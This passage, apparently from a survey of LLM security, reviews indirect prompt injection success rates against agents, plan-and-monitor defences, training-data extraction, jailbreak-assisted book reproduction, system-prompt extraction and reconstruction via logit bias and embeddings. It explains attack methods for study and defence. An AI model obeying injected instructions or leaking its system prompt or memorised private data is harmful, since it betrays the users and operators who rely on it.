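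A large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan gives some idea of how often these attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered coding, operating a computer and calling other tools. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least some against every model. The success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

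As with HackAPrompt, these are rates per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, about 12 attempts would give similar odds. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others. But an attacker can send thousands of emails cheaply, and each time an agent reads a planted web page is another attempt.

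The ranking of models will also become outdated quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Gray Swan has since started a three-week bug bounty that tests agents inside the software companies use to run them.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Because no tested model resisted every injection, some researchers design the application so that a deceived model can do little harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes the general approach, with CaMeL as an example. A trusted planner receives only the user's request and lists the tool calls the task requires. A model then reads emails or web pages, but a separate monitor checks every tool call and can block it.

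In the inbox example, the plan would be to read the unread mail and show the user a summary. The attacker's email could still cause the model to request the address book, but the monitor would block the request because it isn't in the plan. This protection works even if the model doesn't detect the attack. However, the attacker's text could still make the summary misleading.

*PlanGuard* (2026) reports a 0.0% attack success rate and very few false alarms for a design of this kind on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents. This is strong evidence that the design stops the attacks in the benchmark, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it and looks for harmful uses of the calls it permits. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan has to include a payment, and an attacker may try to change the account number.

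Fixed plans also make agents less useful. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an ordinary error, such as a missing piece of software, can break a plan made in advance. The agent then needs to revise its plan based on what it has found, but untrusted data can then influence the new plan. This risk is easiest to avoid in routine tasks, such as summarising mail, because the developer knows beforehand which actions the agent will need. It is much harder in open-ended work such as debugging, where the agent often can't know the next step until it has read the last result.

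## Extracting training data and hidden prompts

An attacker who can query a model may also recover text its owner never meant to show, such as training documents or an application's system prompt. Verma and colleagues classify these attacks as inversion attacks. For training data, they distinguish extraction, which recovers the text itself, from membership inference, which tests only whether a text the attacker already has was in the training set.

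Membership inference can expose private information just by revealing that a record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who learned that a person's record was in the set would also learn that person's diagnosis.

### How models memorize text

Training raises the probability that a model gives to each next token of its training text. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it reduces the loss

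L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

A model that could recite every training document would have the lowest possible loss on them, so memorization is one way to lower the loss. Large models train on too much text to recite it all, and their average loss on training documents is close to their loss on new ones. The difference was only about 10% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Many researchers took such small differences as evidence that large models memorize very little.

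Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize particular training examples even when it doesn't overfit on average. They call a string "k-eidetic memorized" if some prompt makes the model produce it and at most k training documents contain it. A standard software licence appears in thousands of documents, so its k is large and reproducing it does little harm. A private person's phone number might appear in only one document, so its k would be 1.

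### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long, and then had to identify which ones were copied from its training data. Selecting samples by high probability alone worked poorly, because GPT-2 also gave high probability to dull text such as one repeated phrase. They got better results by looking for samples that were far more predictable according to GPT-2 than according to another measure, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program.

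They produced the samples in three ways, ranked each set by six such measures, and picked 100 samples from near the top of each ranking. Through web searches and with help from GPT-2's creators, the researchers confirmed that 604 of the resulting 1,800 candidates were memorized. With the best combination of methods, 67% of the candidates were memorized. Sixteen of the memorized samples contained private individuals' contact details. These rates apply to the most suspicious samples, so an ordinary user would have seen memorized text far less often.

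In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that under simple prompting, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to passages copied from its training data. They then found an attack that made the model drop its chat behaviour and raised this rate about 150-fold. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they tested for it.

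OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues merged four public datasets into nine terabytes of text to compare against. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose that threshold after checking news articles written after one of the datasets was created. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. The method undercounts memorization. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found that 150 were memorized, but they had identified only 70 using the nine terabytes.

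Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published, and their attack didn't work on the other production models they tried. They also gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. A company that ran only this standard test on the chat model would have wrongly concluded that it had memorized almost nothing, because the chat training had changed what the model tended to output without removing the text from its weights.

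*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), a later paper by an overlapping team (Nasr, Rando and colleagues), describes two attacks that undo this training. Together, the attacks recovered thousands of examples.

### Why membership is hard to infer

Most membership tests rely on models giving higher probability to text they trained on. Verma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues in which such tests often did about as well as random guessing. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training sets and the unclear boundary between text that was in them and text that was not. For example, a news story that was never in the training set may share most of its sentences with an agency report that was.

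The tests do better when members and non-members differ in some other way. If all the members are older, a test can succeed by telling old text from new, but that wouldn't help it with two articles from the same week. The survey also cites better results for whole documents and for Korean models, so the tests' performance isn't always near random.

Carlini and colleagues also used membership inference to pick out the copies among their samples, and their best method was right 67% of the time. The apparent contradiction with Duan and colleagues arises because Carlini's team could choose candidates from a huge pool of the model's own output and keep only the extreme cases. It is much easier for an attacker to find any secret than to find out about a particular person's record.

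Extraction can also be evidence that a text was in a model's training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting books from production language models* that a model can only have memorized text it trained on. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage almost certainly trained on it. Failing to extract a text, however, doesn't show that the model never trained on it.

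### Books from production models

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, but had to jailbreak two of the models first. They measured near-verbatim recall, m/|B|, where m is the number of words recovered in order, in closely matching blocks of at least 100 words, and |B| is the book's length in words.

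The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied widely:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (jailbroken) | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (jailbroken) | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that its safeguards worked better against this method, not that it had memorized less. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and as expected the extraction failed.

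In March, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made a larger claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned three models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including books by unrelated authors. Some of the reproduced passages were longer than 460 words.

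Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the headline percentage. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, objects that Liu and colleagues counted matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They also searched for matches in 100 pooled outputs per excerpt, which together were roughly 100 times as long as the book. The summaries in the prompts could also have leaked some of the wording.

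Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, matches covered 48.5% of the average book, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of more than 50 words, which is a little under 3% of the book. Chance and leaked wording can't easily explain everything, though, because matches covered an average of only 7.4% before GPT-4o was fine-tuned. For *Coraline*, the long matches alone covered 68.9% of the text. Fine-tuning evidently brings out memorized text, and for a few books a great deal of it, but the 85–90% figure is a poor guide to how much.

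The survey classifies attacks by the highest level of access they require, so this would be a training attack, even though OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning through their APIs. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks other than those they list under data inversion can also leak training data.

### Asking for a hidden prompt or reconstructing it

The simplest way to get a system prompt is to ask the model for it. Zhang and Ippolito tested this on 11 models in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), using three collections of prompts. For seven open models, the average rate of exact recovery ranged from 42.5% to 74.1%, and approximate recovery from 67.9% to 94.5%. On one collection, the attack recovered only 14.4% of the prompts word for word from a small Llama 2 chat model, but 76.5% approximately. An approximate version would probably be enough for a competitor who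 wants to copy a product.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities that another model, the target, gives to every possible next token. The prompt shifts many of these probabilities slightly. For example, a prompt about mortgages might make "loan" a little more likely even when the target is about to write "Hello". Prompts were no harder to reconstruct from larger target models.

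Verma and colleagues call reconstruction "more sure-fire" than jailbreaking a model for its prompt, though they grant that it takes much more skill. They cite the reconstructed prompts' high BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The score could be high even if most of the prompts contained errors, so it can't be compared with Zhang and Ippolito's exact-recovery rates. An advantage of reconstruction is that the target model can't refuse. But the method depends on probabilities that, as Ahmed and colleagues note, users of production models typically can't see. Asking is therefore more practical for an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot, and "sure-fire" applies only to an attacker who has the probabilities and a well-trained inversion model.

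Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) later strengthened reconstruction in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by using the probabilities from several steps of a reply instead of one. They also report strong results on system prompts, which they describe as a harder target.

Other researchers don't use probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) defines the task as recovering a user's prompt from a single reply, or a system prompt from many replies to different questions. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate text in reverse, from the reply back to the prompt, but its formal definition of success accepts any prompt that could have produced the reply. A reply of "Yes" fits many prompts, so a short answer may not contain enough information to identify the real one.

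### Working out probabilities the API doesn't show

Some APIs hid the probabilities, but attackers could still recover them through an option called logit bias. A model gives every token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Logit bias lets a developer add a number to a token's score, for example to discourage an unwanted word. If the model always outputs the token with the highest score, an attacker can measure the gap between that token's score and another's by finding the smallest addition that makes the model output the other token.

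The gaps are all the attacker needs, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If token i trails the leader by dᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(−dᵢ) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 0, 1 and 3 below the highest, the numerators are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which add up to 1.418. Dividing each numerator by this total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

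Each query halves the range where the gap could lie, so narrowing that range from 32 to 0.001 takes about 15 queries. The attacker has to repeat the search for every token, which would take about 1.5 million queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues found a faster method in 2024. A model computes all its scores from a much shorter list of numbers, its hidden state, whose length is called the hidden dimension. If the hidden state had only two numbers, two scores would usually determine all the others, once the attacker had learned how the scores depend on one another. The number of searches therefore grows with the hidden dimension. With a hidden dimension of 4,000, the 1.5 million queries would fall to about 60,000, plus those needed to learn how the scores are related. The same property lets an attacker recover the parameters of the model's last layer, which the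 survey counts as a side-channel attack.

Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI had been relying on the slowness of the older search for protection, and a faster search weakens that defence. Removing the logit bias option works better, because the attacker then sees which token the model chose but can't measure how likely the others were. Sampling many replies would still give rough probabilities for common tokens, but a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about once in a billion samples. Verma and colleagues know of no way to recover the full probabilities without logit bias, and they report that most providers no longer offer it. Removing it takes away a simple way for developers to steer the model's wording, and it doesn't affect attacks that use only the text of the replies.

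### Embeddings and side channels

Search databases often store documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that embedding inversion can turn back into text. One method, Vec2Text, guesses the text, then repeatedly computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess. The survey puts stored embeddings at the same entry point as the API, but an API account doesn't normally let a customer read another company's database, so the attacker usually needs a breach or a careless supplier first. Developers have good reason to guard embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves.

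Deduplication is a privacy measure, but it also creates a side channel, because the presence of one passage can reveal that another was removed. Debenedetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can use this side channel to infer whether a text was in the training data, with a level of confidence that ordinary membership tests rarely reach. Filters on a model's output can leak in a similar way. If a filter blocks only text copied from the training data, each block confirms that the text was in that data.

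### What the defences cost

Differential privacy gives the strongest guarantee. It adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record can affect the result very much. In its simplest form, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, which leaves little for an attacker to detect. But the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each email is a record and a phone number appears in 50 emails, including all 50 can make an outcome up to e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. Carlini and colleagues add that this kind of training takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate, partly because the model fails to learn rare material.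 They noted in 2020 that leading language models didn't use it.

Deduplicating the training data takes fewer resources but protects less against extraction. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the open model Pythia trained with and without deduplication. For the larger model, they estimated that an attacker could extract at least 6.76 million distinct 50-token sequences from either version. The share of output tokens that came from memorized passages rose slightly with deduplication, from 0.548% to 0.596%. They attribute this to coarse filtering, which left many repeated passages in place. Even perfect deduplication wouldn't prevent all extraction, since Carlini and colleagues recovered some text that appeared in only one document.

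The survey recommends adding random noise to embeddings, which it says can block accurate reconstruction while preserving search quality. The developer has to choose the amount carefully, because too much noise will make the search return the wrong documents. The remedy for system prompts is simpler, since a developer can keep passwords and confidential data out of them so that a thief gets only the instructions.

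### Stolen prompts and the four goals

An attacker can steal a system prompt by jailbreaking the chatbot or by reconstructing the prompt from the model's output probabilities. Verma and colleagues write that jailbreaks "primarily" compromise integrity, but they associate prompt theft with confidentiality. A company that recorded incidents by type of attack would therefore log the same loss under two goals. HackAPrompt's hidden-key task had the same ambiguity, because a successful contestant had both overridden the instructions and stolen a secret. The survey's table of goals is more flexible, listing "obtain unauthorized information" among the aims of an attacker who has access only to the text box. It is safer to record what an attacker took separately from the method they used.

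Extracted novels fit the four goals even less well. The survey defines attacks on privacy as the theft of sensitive or confidential data. A bestseller is not sensitive or confidential, though extracting it could harm the copyright holder. Personal details from public web pages are a borderline case. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can violate someone's privacy by repeating, in an unrelated conversation, a phone number they posted for a software project. A red team that looked only for leaked secrets would miss both the novel and the phone number.
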